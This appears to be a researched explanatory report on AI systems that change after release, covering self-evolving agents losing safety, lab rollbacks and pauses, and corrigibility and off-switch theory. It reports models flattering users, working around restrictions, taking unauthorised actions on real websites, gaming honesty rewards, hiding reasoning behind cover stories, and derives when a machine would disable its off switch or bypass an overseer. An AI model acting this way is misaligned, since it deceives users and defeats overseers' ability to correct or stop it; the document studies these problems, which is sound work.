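However, a later version can eventually replace the original as the standard. Most AI devices reach the American market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the law requires a comparison with the version before those changes, which prevents a permitted decline from becoming the new standard. But once the FDA has cleared the modified device in a later submission, that version can serve as the comparison. During that later review, the agency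 will want to know the device's current performance, but it does not intend to reassess whether the earlier changes were adequate. If it accepted a sensitivity of 88% as the new starting point, another 2-point margin would allow a fall to 86%.

Outsiders have little way of checking what happens between submissions. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found that the public summaries of the 34 radiology devices described no continuous monitoring and no predefined level of drift that would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain both, because manufacturers can leave trade secrets out of the summaries. The FDA's database of adverse events is also unlikely to help. According to *AEGIS*, it cannot capture gradual decline, because nobody has to report gradual decline as an event.

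The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) traces the difficulty to a regulatory system in which the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Congress has since ordered the agency to report whether it needs new legal powers to monitor these devices after release. According to the Congressional Research Service, some people want such powers, while others think the existing ones are flexible enough.

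## AI agents that change after release, 2023 to 2026

An AI agent consists of a language model (a neural network trained to predict text) and software that lets the model act, for example by running code, browsing the web or sending messages. The software usually also lets the model save information for later use, so an agent can behave differently after a month of use even if nobody has changed the network. By contrast, a regulator who approves a locked medical device can expect the same device to be in use a year later.

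### What can change

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws on 683 papers and divides the changeable parts of an agent into weights, memory, tools and workflow. The workflow is the sequence of steps the agent follows, so it belongs with the agent's standing instructions.

| Part | How it changes | In products in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model trains on its own attempts or on users' reactions | Not in leading models, as far as is publicly known |
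| Memory | The agent saves facts, preferences and past attempts, and looks them up later | Widely |
| Tools | The agent writes or downloads small programs and reuses them | In agents that can save files or "skills" |
| Instructions | The agent edits its standing orders or its workflow | In some agents, such as the open-source OpenClaw |

Research versions of the last three appeared in 2023. Reflexion stored an agent's criticisms of its own attempts, Voyager saved successful actions as reusable skills, and MemGPT moved information between a model's immediate context and a longer-term store. By 2026, according to *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, memory was widely used, while changing the weights after release was still a research topic.

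In October 2026, Chen and colleagues described the parameters of released models as largely fixed. That was probably still true in December, though the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative complains that developers disclose little about how often they update their models.

There is plenty of demand for models that learn from use by updating their weights, since a frozen model can repeat a mistake however often its user corrects it. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which is a network's tendency to overwrite old learning with new. A network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn at all. The Oxford piece points out that a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as its skills, so new learning could overwrite that too.

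### The misevolution experiments

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested all four kinds of change. They use "misevolution" for self-improvement that has unintended and undesirable results. In their description, an agent changes after each task by a rule of the form

new agent = f(current agent, record of the task, feedback)

and designers choose f to improve performance on the tasks. Safety isn't part of that aim, so the experiments measured whether it fell as a side effect.

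To study changes in weights, researchers compared models before and after self-training. One method, Absolute-Zero, has a model alternately invent coding problems and solve them. Another, AgentGen, generates simulated environments in which a 70-billion-parameter model practises planning. All the models became less safe on standard tests. Safety fell even when the self-generated training data contained nothing openly harmful. It declined gradually in two smaller models tested every ten steps during 200 steps of Absolute-Zero training. A third system, SEAgent, learned to operate a computer by practising the parts of tasks it had failed. It stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

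The memory experiments did not change the model's weights. An agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing software bugs and saved the strategies it had learned. When given these strategies, the agent refused 54.4% of harmful coding requests, down from 99.4%. The share of requests for which it produced harmful results rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, with the ratings each action had received. Some models copied the highly rated actions even where they were plainly wrong. When a user had been shot, one medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

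A longer simulation showed how such a habit can form. A customer service agent behaved safely until about round 60 of 100, then suddenly got much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, which taught it to associate refunds with high ratings. Its decline came from this one incident rather than building up over many steps, as it had in the self-trained models.

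In the test of tools, each of eight models received a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive of files, and could save a program for doing it. Each then received a similar task in which using the program carelessly would be dangerous. On average across the models, the result was unsafe in 65.5% of 25 cases. (The paper's introduction gives over 76%, but 76% was the highest result among the eight models.) Sometimes the saved program was flawed, and sometimes it was sound but the agent left out a check.

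In another test, the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. GPT-4o refused one of the 371 samples (0.27%), and the best model refused 7.28%.

A program called AFlow searched over 20 rounds for a better workflow for a coding agent. The winning design, which looked harmless, made three independent attempts and combined them into one answer. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and when the request was harmful, the most detailed answer was often the most harmful.

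The safeguards in this table were extra safety training for the weights and an added instruction to the model for everything else.

| Part changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute-Zero, 7 billion parameters) | Safe responses | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
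| Memory (average over models) | Unsafe choices in the four fields | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Tools (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals of malicious projects | Not applicable | 7.28% | 69.0% |
| Workflow (Qwen2.5-72B) | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

These results are good evidence that an agent can become less safe without any change to its weights, but weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. For the comparison across models, the researchers wrote the misleading memories themselves, so they tested whether a model follows bad memories, not whether it would collect them. The malicious projects tested an attack rather than ordinary use. The experiments with self-training, bug fixing and AFlow come closest to ordinary self-improvement, but they cover only a handful of systems.

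### The 2026 follow-up

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, repeated the memory and tool experiments on 11 newer models. Several people worked on both papers, so this was not an independent replication. The memory test again had 40 cases, ten in each field. The ten models other than Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave these results:

| Field | Unsafe answers without memories | Unsafe answers with memories |
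|---|---|---|
| Sales | 40–80% | 70–100% |
| Customer service | 0–10% | 90–100% |
| Medicine | 0% | 50–100% |
| Finance | 0–10% | 0–60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any field, with or without memories. This is weak evidence because it comes from one model, but it suggests that misleading memories do not always lead to unsafe behaviour.

In sales, the other ten models were often unsafe before they had any memories, whereas the 2025 study found no unsafe answers without memory. Either the newer models are less safe in this field or the two teams judged the answers differently. In 2025 both a person and an AI judge checked the answers, while in 2026 the judge was an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each field also had only ten cases, so one disputed judgment could change a score by ten percentage points.

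Adding a warning to the instructions had inconsistent effects. It cut GPT-5.2's unsafe answers from 100% to 0% in sales but left them at 100% in customer service. It raised unsafe answers in sales from 80% to 100% for both Kimi K2 and Seed-OSS.

In the tool experiments, agents unsafely reused one of their own tools in 24% to 56% of cases, averaging about 43%. The 2025 figure was higher, at 65.5%, but the newer count includes a case only if the agent actually reused the saved tool. Liu and colleagues report a rate of zero before self-improvement, which is true by definition because an agent with no saved tools cannot reuse one.

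Agents adopted malicious projects in 82% to 95% of cases. A reminder about security reduced the rate from 95% to 3% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 86% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but made almost no difference for Seed-OSS. Some models seem to fail mainly because nothing prompts them to look for malicious code, which is relatively easy to fix.

The same team ran OpenClaw agents for 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents could edit their own memories and a "SOUL" file containing their core instructions. The researchers tested the agents' resistance to 30 attacks before and after, and concluded that taking part may not make agents less safe. The trial was short and the tests covered only one kind of attack, but the result is a counterexample to the idea that agents always get worse when they rewrite themselves.

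### How often does harmless self-improvement drift?

Nobody has a good estimate of how often an agent drifts when its experience is harmless. Chen and colleagues make this point in their October 2026 survey, noting that experiments in which harm spreads through an attack, or in which one bad lesson carries over to new tasks, do not establish that rate.

In a test called SkillMisevo-Bench, agents learned skills from a series of tasks, some of them malicious, and then started fresh sessions in which they could reuse those skills. Attacks succeeded in 16.0% of the later tests after no malicious tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. The malicious tasks therefore don't account for all of the 41.3%. Part of the 16.0% may be how the model behaved before it learned anything, so that figure doesn't measure drift.

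The survey therefore calls for a separate test with no attacker. The agent works through ordinary successes, failures, refusals and corrections, and improves itself as usual. Testers ask it the same safety questions at intervals to see whether its behaviour has changed. They also record which changes the agent considered, adopted and rejected, and what evidence it never had access to. Without those records, they might find drift but not know whether it came from the choice of lessons or from how the agent later used them.

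Chen and colleagues propose three measures. The first concerns promotions, which are changes that give a lesson a more permanent, general or powerful role. For example, a note that one customer wanted a refund might become a rule for all customers.

safe promotion rate = promotions that pass the safety checks / all promotions

boundary drift = distance between the agent's answers to the safety questions now and at the start

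negative-evidence coverage = failures, refusals and corrections that the agent kept or consulted / all those it observed

If the refund agent makes 20 promotions and 18 pass, its safe promotion rate is 90%. But if it consults only 10 of the 40 failures, refusals and corrections it observes, its negative-evidence coverage is 25%, so it has learned mostly from its successes. Boundary drift needs more interpretation, because an agent that stops refusing ten harmful requests may get the same score as one that starts refusing ten harmless ones.

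The scoring method also has to stay fixed. Some experimental systems change the evaluator along with the agent, so a higher score may only mean that the standard has changed. These are proposals, and Chen and colleagues say that the measures are not yet established and that the test might find no drift, which would be informative for the conditions it covered.

### The claimed trilemma

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that no society of AI agents can continuously improve itself, remain completely isolated from outside correction, and keep its safety unchanged, all at the same time.

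In the model, π is the ideal distribution of outputs, which the agents would produce if they fully met human standards of safety, and P is their actual distribution. In each round, the agents generate N outputs, perhaps filter them, and retrain to make those outputs more likely. Isolation means that the agents' next state depends only on their present state, not on new information about π.

A standard theorem in information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

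information about π in the next state ≤ information about π in the present state

Copying a photograph repeatedly cannot add detail to it, for much the same reason.

The rest of the argument concerns rare behaviours. If a behaviour has probability p, the chance that it is missing from all N outputs is

(1 − p)^N

With 1,000 outputs, a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time will almost certainly appear. One that occurs 0.1% of the time has a 37% chance of being absent, and at 0.01% the chance is 90%. Refusing some unusual but dangerous request could easily be that rare. When the behaviour is absent, nothing in the new training data preserves it, just as an oven without persistent excitation produces no data to keep its estimates steady. Wang and colleagues assume that if the behaviour and everything similar to it are missing, its probability shrinks on average by a fixed fraction each round,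 apart from a small remainder, so it fades over many rounds.

An isolated system could plausibly lose safe behaviour this way, but the argument does not prove that every such system must. The inequality allows the information to stay the same. An isolated system that kept an unchanging copy of its original safety filter would lose nothing that the filter contained. The decline comes from the assumption about missing behaviours, which Wang and colleagues do not derive. Their theorem also assumes that some important safe behaviour has already become rare. In the corollary, they claim only that isolated self-improvement "typically" degrades safety, and they give no rate.

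The measure of safety is also odd. Wang and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = sum over all outputs of π × log(π / P)

which counts any departure from the ideal as a loss of safety. Suppose that there are two equally good ways to decline a dangerous request, and the ideal uses each half of the time. An agent that uses one of them 99% of the time and the other 1% scores about 1.61, although it never does anything harmful. An agent that complies with the dangerous request 10% of the time and splits the rest evenly scores only 0.11. By this measure the harmless agent is much less safe.

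The evidence from Moltbook doesn't fit the theorem's conditions very well. Wang and colleagues describe agents that invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others that joined in with a post about destroying human civilisation. They chose these examples by hand, and some of the posts may have been role-play. At least one episode began with an extreme prompt from a user, so the network was not isolated from people. The agents were also reacting to each other's posts, not retraining on them. Wang and colleagues also built two small closed systems from an 8-billion-parameter model, which are closer to the theory, and report that safety declined there too.

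Chen and colleagues treat the trilemma as a design constraint rather than a universal law, which seems right. The trilemma gives designers a reason to keep some outside check on a system that retrains on its own output. But contact with the outside world may not be enough, since the refund agent learned its bad behavior from a customer's rating.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

A test at release examines an agent in one state. Pacchiardi and colleagues write the agent's output as a draw from

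p(output | z, input)

where z is everything the agent carries forward, such as its conversation so far, its memories and its weights. In a frozen system that remembers nothing between requests, z never changes, so a test result stays valid. In a learning system, the test describes the starting state z₀. Each user's agent then moves to a different z, and the same question can get a different answer.

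An agent can change in this way without anyone acting improperly. In one of the Oxford piece's examples, a coding assistant learns from security researchers discussing software flaws for good reasons, and becomes better at exploiting those flaws than the released version was. The legal rules on updates are hard to apply to such gradual change because there is no obvious point at which a new version begins.

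Testing every agent after every change would be impossible for a service with millions of users. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose studying trajectories, meaning how an agent's behaviour changes over time as it learns. Before release, testers would run many copies of the agent through long simulated histories, with simulated users who react to what it does. At intervals they would pause learning and measure what each copy can do and what it tends to do. Pausing would also prevent the agent from learning to pass the test. The results would show which kinds of behaviour the agent can develop and how often it develops them. They could also be used to train a monitor that, after release, forecasts how a particular user's agent will change.

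One serious obstacle to forecasting an agent's behaviour is that the behaviour may be chaotic, so that tiny differences grow. If an error in measuring the agent's state doubled every ten sessions, for example, an initial error of 0.1% would reach 10% after about 66 sessions. Measuring the state ten times as precisely would extend the forecast by only about 33 sessions.

The agent may also settle into one of several stable patterns, some of which testers never see. If one history in 10,000 leads to a harmful pattern, a test of 1,000 histories has a 90% chance of missing it, but about 100 in a million users would encounter it. An attacker could look for such histories.

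Pacchiardi and colleagues don't know how common either problem is in real agents, and they mainly argue for finding out. They suggest studying today's memory systems first and designing future ones to be more predictable. For example, an update rule can be contractive, meaning that two copies of an agent with different histories become more alike as they receive the same new experience. If each update cuts the difference by a tenth, the difference halves in about seven updates. But a contractive agent also forgets what made its history different, which may be what the user wanted it to remember. Designers could also limit how much experience an agent can accumulate, or pause learning when a monitor can no longer predict the result.

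The Oxford piece suggests several rules for governing such systems. A developer might have to keep a model within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, log what the model learns, or separate the parts responsible for safety from the parts that learn. A distance limit would need care, because the refund agent's behaviour collapsed after a single lesson, which would be a very small change by most measures.

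The piece also proposes inspecting the model's internals after each batch of updates to check whether the mechanisms behind its refusals are still there. This could in principle give earlier warning than behavioural tests, since a mechanism might weaken before the behaviour changes. But current methods describe a network that isn't changing, and nobody has mature tools for tracking a mechanism as the network keeps learning.

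### Whether reflection could change an agent's goals

In the misevolution experiments, agents changed because of training or feedback. Some AI safety researchers also worry that a more capable agent might change its goals by thinking about them.

The argument is roughly that training leaves an agent with several tendencies, such as pleasing the customer, following company policy and finishing the task. These usually lead to the same action, so tests rarely show which one matters most. An agent that can review its own records may notice cases in which the tendencies conflict and work out a general rule for resolving such conflicts. If it saves the rule in its memory or standing instructions, the rule will affect later decisions, including ones unlike anything in the tests. The agent would then have changed its goals, or at least its priorities, without anyone retraining it.

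Agents already have the means to do this, since OpenClaw agents can edit the file that contains their core instructions. But the argument assumes that an agent has something like goals to revise, and researchers have not yet isolated a separate goal inside even a small planning network. Even if it does, the refund agent could equally have kept its goal of satisfying customers and formed a wrong belief about how to achieve it.

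Some also argue that a capable agent would resist such changes, because becoming an agent that wants something else would make the result it currently wants less likely. This argument applies best to an agent with one clear goal. An agent with several conflicting tendencies has no settled goal to protect, so the worry about reflection is strongest for agents of that kind.

The direction of the change is also uncertain, since reflection might lead an agent to take its instructions more seriously. Shao and colleagues prompted a very modest kind of reflection by telling agents to treat their memories as references and decide independently, and unsafe choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The possibility is therefore worth testing for, but the argument gives little basis for estimating how likely it is.

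### Reading an agent's reasoning and notes

Many language models write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought" before they answer. Reading this text has been one of the more useful ways to inspect the models, because an overseer can do it without understanding the network. The text has never been a complete record, since a model can also do some of its reasoning internally.

An agent's written reasoning is harder to rely on when the agent keeps learning after release. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that a monitor tuned to the released version's reasoning may raise false alarms or miss new kinds of failure as the agent changes. They still include readable reasoning and memory among the defences that should accompany trajectory testing.

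An agent's memories and standing instructions are often still in plain language, so an operator who read the refund agent's notes might have found the lesson about refunds and ratings and deleted it. This works only while agents write in a language that people can read. On Moltbook, one agent proposed replacing English with a more compact language of 256 logical symbols, and a few others replied enthusiastically and offered improvements. Their replies do not show that agents are about to abandon English, but an operator who relies on reading an agent's notes would be wise to require plain language.

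## Rolling back, suspending and shutting down, 2016 to 2026

When an operator cannot simply delete a bad lesson from an agent's notes, the less precise options are to restore an earlier version, narrow where the system may operate, suspend it or retire it. Journalists tend to call all of these "shutting down", but they need different preparation and have different drawbacks.

| Act | What must exist beforehand | What it costs |
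|---|---|---|
| Restoring an earlier version | A saved copy that worked, including its memory and tools | Everything useful the system has gained since |
| Narrowing where it operates | A boundary that the operator can enforce | The service outside the boundary, and experience of those conditions |
| Suspending it | A safe state to stop in, and a way to manage without the system for a while | The system's work until it restarts |
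| Retiring it | A replacement, or a decision to do without one | The system itself, and whatever people had built around its particular behaviour |

Saved copies are useful only if they go back far enough. Suppose an assistant that learns every day goes wrong on day 10, and nobody notices until day 40. If the operator keeps copies for only two weeks, all of them are bad. Restoring a copy from day 9, if one still exists, loses 31 days of learning, most of which may have been fine. If the behaviour got worse gradually, there is no obvious day to go back to. Restoring a copy also doesn't undo anything the assistant did in the meantime, such as sending messages or deleting files.

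Some systems can reach a safe state more easily than others. An agent that fills in spreadsheets can usually stop between actions, while a driverless car has to find somewhere to pull over. An aircraft has no safe state until it lands, so suspending an autopilot in flight means handing over to a pilot or a fallback controller. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it in a safe state, with a "stop" button or something similar, but the EU has postponed this and the other obligations for such systems.

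### Facebook's negotiating agents, 2017

The best-known story of an AI shutdown, which is mostly wrong, is about the agents in *Deal or No Deal? End-to-End Learning for Negotiation Dialogues*. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, most of them at Facebook's AI laboratory, published the paper in June 2017. The agents exchanged messages in English to divide up books, hats and balls. Each item was worth a different number of points to each agent, and neither could see the other's values.

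The researchers trained a network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They then had two copies negotiate with each other and used reinforcement learning to favour messages that led to more points. When both copies learned at once, their messages diverged from human language and became full of repeated words. The reward depended only on points, so the copies were not penalised for departing from English.

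Lewis and colleagues wanted agents that could negotiate with people, so they changed the experiment. They kept one of the two agents fixed at the version that imitated people, let only the other learn, and mixed in more training on the human dialogues.

About six weeks later, news outlets reported that Facebook had shut down an AI after it invented its own language, and some said the engineers had panicked. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, replied publicly that changing the settings of an experiment is not shutting down an AI, and that by that standard researchers shut one down every time they stop a program. The published paper supports Batra, because it mentions the divergence in language only in passing, as the reason for keeping one agent fixed.

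Nobody was using these agents, so there was no service to suspend. Their language changed during training, while the researchers were watching to see what training would produce, so the change was not drift.

### The GPT-4o rollback, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which it later rolled back. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, behaviour OpenAI calls sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the problem, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

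OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision to release the update. The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. The company gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

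The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this can happen:

| | Main signal | User ratings | Total at 90% main, 10% ratings | Total at 60% main, 40% ratings |
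|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 8 | 4 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Flattering answer | 6 | 9 | 6.3 | 7.2 |

Both answers' scores are unchanged, but training favours the honest answer under the old weights and the flattering one under the new weights. The preference switches when the main signal's share falls below five-sevenths, or about 71%.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had enough evidence from early use that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The earlier version still existed and the company knew how it behaved, so OpenAI mainly lost the update's intended improvements, including fresher data and better use of memory. It then added tests for sycophancy and promised to block future releases over behavioural problems even when quantitative results looked good.

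OpenAI had changed the weights deliberately before release, and they stayed fixed during those four days, so this was mostly not drift either. OpenAI found that a user's saved memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, which would be a change during use, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI found it harder to retire the same model than to roll it back. In August 2025 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. GPT-5 was more capable, but many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner and complained. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

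### Rollbacks and pauses inside the laboratories, 2026

A rollback is much easier before release. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had begun to address notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that didn't mention one, and to add excessive caveats to win a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint, a copy saved during training, from before the model had learned these habits. It also changed the training tasks, because the original ones would probably have taught the model the same habits again.

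By spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month and rebuilt its system for reviewing them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for faults such as rewards that a model could win by cheating. A company can therefore also freeze the process that shapes a model, though this slows progress.

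OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the suspension of an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. Some of its actions looked acceptable individually but added up to something its users would not have approved. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour, which appeared during limited, monitored use by staff. OpenAI then paused their access.

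OpenAI then wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to keep following its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that tracks the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work and alert the user. To check the monitor, the company reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention several weeks later.

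The rerun is moderately good evidence that the safeguards work on known problems, but weaker evidence that they work on new ones, because OpenAI designed them with the known problems in mind. OpenAI also published no figures, and it notes that the model would not necessarily misbehave in the same way twice.

The persistence in this case came from training, but there was also a small element of drift. OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well as a task went on, so the information guiding the model at the end of a long task could differ from what the user had given it at the start.

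More pauses followed that summer, after models from both companies gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly suspended its own tests too. It also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by the end of August, with new monitoring. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that OpenAI had committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, and that neither company was stopping development.

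In October Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had worked around restrictions and submitted information on real websites when it should not have, in some cases on sites run by US government agencies. The company found minimal real-world impact and notified the agencies.

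Anthropic suspended the models' access to the live web during tests but kept the models running. This probably makes the tests less realistic for models that will browse the web for customers, and behaviour that appears only on real sites will be harder to find before release. The incidents are not evidence of drift, because Anthropic did not attribute them to any change in the models during use.

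### California's freeway bar on Waymo, November 2026

Companies made all of these decisions about their own systems, but in November 2026 a regulator restricted one. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) modified Waymo's permit to bar its driverless taxis from the state's freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) describes the incidents that led to the ban: on 5 November three of the cars entered an active construction closure, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. The DMV called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard".

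The department was responding to repeated incidents. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over construction zones. In June the company filed a recall report describing more than a dozen entries into closed work zones, and it resumed freeway rides later in the year. The November incidents suggested that the correction had not worked.

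Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also claims that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. That figure is relevant to whether the cars should be on the road at all, but it doesn't resolve the DMV's concern, because construction zones make up a small part of all driving. A serious weakness there could have little effect on the average and still endanger workers.

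Under the bar, Waymo could still run its cars on city streets and test on freeways with a trained specialist at the wheel. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority. To have the bar lifted, Waymo must show that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no timetable for lifting it.

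Neither account suggests that the cars' software changed by itself. The case is closer to environment shift, though road works are common enough that a designer should expect them.

Apart from the forgotten instructions at OpenAI, nobody traced any of these cases to drift during use. Operators mostly stopped systems over behaviour that training had produced and tests had missed. This is partly because the leading commercial models did not update their weights after release. Gradual drift is also less likely than a sudden failure to prompt operators to stop a system.

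### Would a goal-directed system accept being stopped?

In each of these cases, people could still stop the system. Some researchers worry that a more capable system pursuing a goal would have a reason to keep people from stopping it.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, even though its goal gives it a reason to resist. It must tolerate being switched off or modified, must not deceive or manipulate its makers, and should repair or report broken safety measures. Any new systems it builds should have the same properties.

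A machine may disable its off switch even if it has no wish to survive. Suppose a machine scores 10 for finishing a task and 0 if it is switched off. There is a 30% chance that someone will press the switch, and disabling it takes 1 point off the machine's score. Leaving the switch alone gives an expected score of 0.7 × 10 = 7, and disabling it gives 10 − 1 = 9, so a machine that picks the option with the higher expected score disables the switch.

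Making shutdown attractive to a system doesn't help. If being switched off scores higher than doing its task, the system's best plan is to get someone to press the switch, perhaps by doing something alarming.

Soares and colleagues examined a compromise called utility indifference, which gives the machine extra utility when it is switched off, equal to what it loses by not finishing. Shutdown is then worth 10, the same as finishing. Disabling the switch is still worth 9, while leaving it alone is worth 10 whether or not anyone presses it, so the machine leaves it alone.

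But suppose the wire to the switch is fraying, and repairing it would reduce the machine's utility from 10 to 9.9. The machine will let the switch fail. For the same reason, it will not give up any utility to ensure that a program it writes obeys the switch, or to leave its work in a tidy state in case somebody stops it. No proposal in the 2015 paper met all of its requirements.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong studied the narrower problem of what a system learns from being stopped. In their example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or do the more valuable job of fetching boxes from outside. If it rains while the robot is outside, someone has to stop it and carry it in. If sorting earns a reward of 0.6 and fetching earns 1, but rain interrupts half the trips, the average reward for fetching drops to 0.5. The robot then learns to stay indoors, which the people who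 stopped it did not intend.

A common learning method called Q-learning avoids this. It scores each step by

reward + discount × value of the best action available next

where the discount makes later rewards count for less. It uses the best next action even if an operator forces a different one, so the interruption does not lower the score of going outside. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some other methods can be changed to have the same property. This keeps interruptions from biasing the learning, but it does not cover a system that can foresee an interruption and plan around it.

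### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, models a machine that is trying to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Take an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Switching off is worth 0, and acting at once is worth

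0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

If the overseer always judges correctly, they allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The machine gains 2 by deferring because the overseer has information that it lacks. In general, if U is the unknown value of the action, deferring to a perfect overseer is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than either 0 or the average of U.

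Real overseers make mistakes. If the overseer errs with probability e, they allow a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e

This is less than 7 when e exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. Above that value, the machine rates bypassing the overseer as the better option, even though its objective is to help.

The limit also depends on the machine's confidence. If it assigns a probability of 0.99 to a good outcome, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the machine does better by acting once e exceeds about 2%. A system that learns during use usually becomes more confident, so it could defer at first and later stop, even if nobody had changed its aims or its overseer.

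### How opacity raises the error rate

An overseer who cannot see what an action will do, or why the machine proposes it, will make more mistakes. Suppose that the overseer understands a share u of the proposals and judges those correctly, and that good and bad proposals are equally hard to understand. If they toss a coin over the rest, the error rate is

e = (1 − u) / 2

If the overseer understands every proposal, e is 0. If the overseer understands half of them, e is 25%, which is above the limit of 18%. The machine does better by deferring only if the overseer understands more than 7/11 of the proposals, or about 64%.

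A sensible overseer would not toss a coin, though. They would probably have a rule for proposals that they don't understand, and the choice of rule matters a great deal:

| Rule for proposals the overseer does not understand | Value of deferring | When deferring beats acting | Chance of a harmful action if u is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 3.5 + 5.5u | u above 64% | 2.5% |
| Forbid them | 9u | u above 78% | None |
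| Allow them | 7 + 2u | Whenever u is above zero | 5% |

The rule that protects people best if the machine follows it also gives the machine the strongest incentive to bypass it, while the rule that always gives the machine an incentive to defer protects people least. An overseer can avoid this trade-off only by understanding more of the machine's proposals, which is a practical reason to make systems readable.

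Opacity may also leave an overseer worse off than random guessing would. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on insiders' accounts, that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a cover story. An overseer who believes every cover story allows every action, good or bad, so deferring is worth exactly 7, the same as acting. The machine would then lose nothing by leaving the off switch alone, but the switch would not protect anyone.

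In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues extended the off-switch game to cases where the overseer has less information than the machine. They found that even if the overseer reasons perfectly and the machine shares the overseer's aims, the machine may still do best by sometimes acting without asking. Giving the overseer a little more information did not always make the machine defer more often.

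### Objections to the model

The most important objection is that the model assumes the hard part, a machine that already has the overseer's goal and is unsure only about the details. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, ran to the end wall regardless of what anyone wanted. If a machine has learned a target by which the action above is always worth 10, a perfect overseer can only lower its score. Deferring is worth 9 on average, because the overseer stops the action one time in ten.

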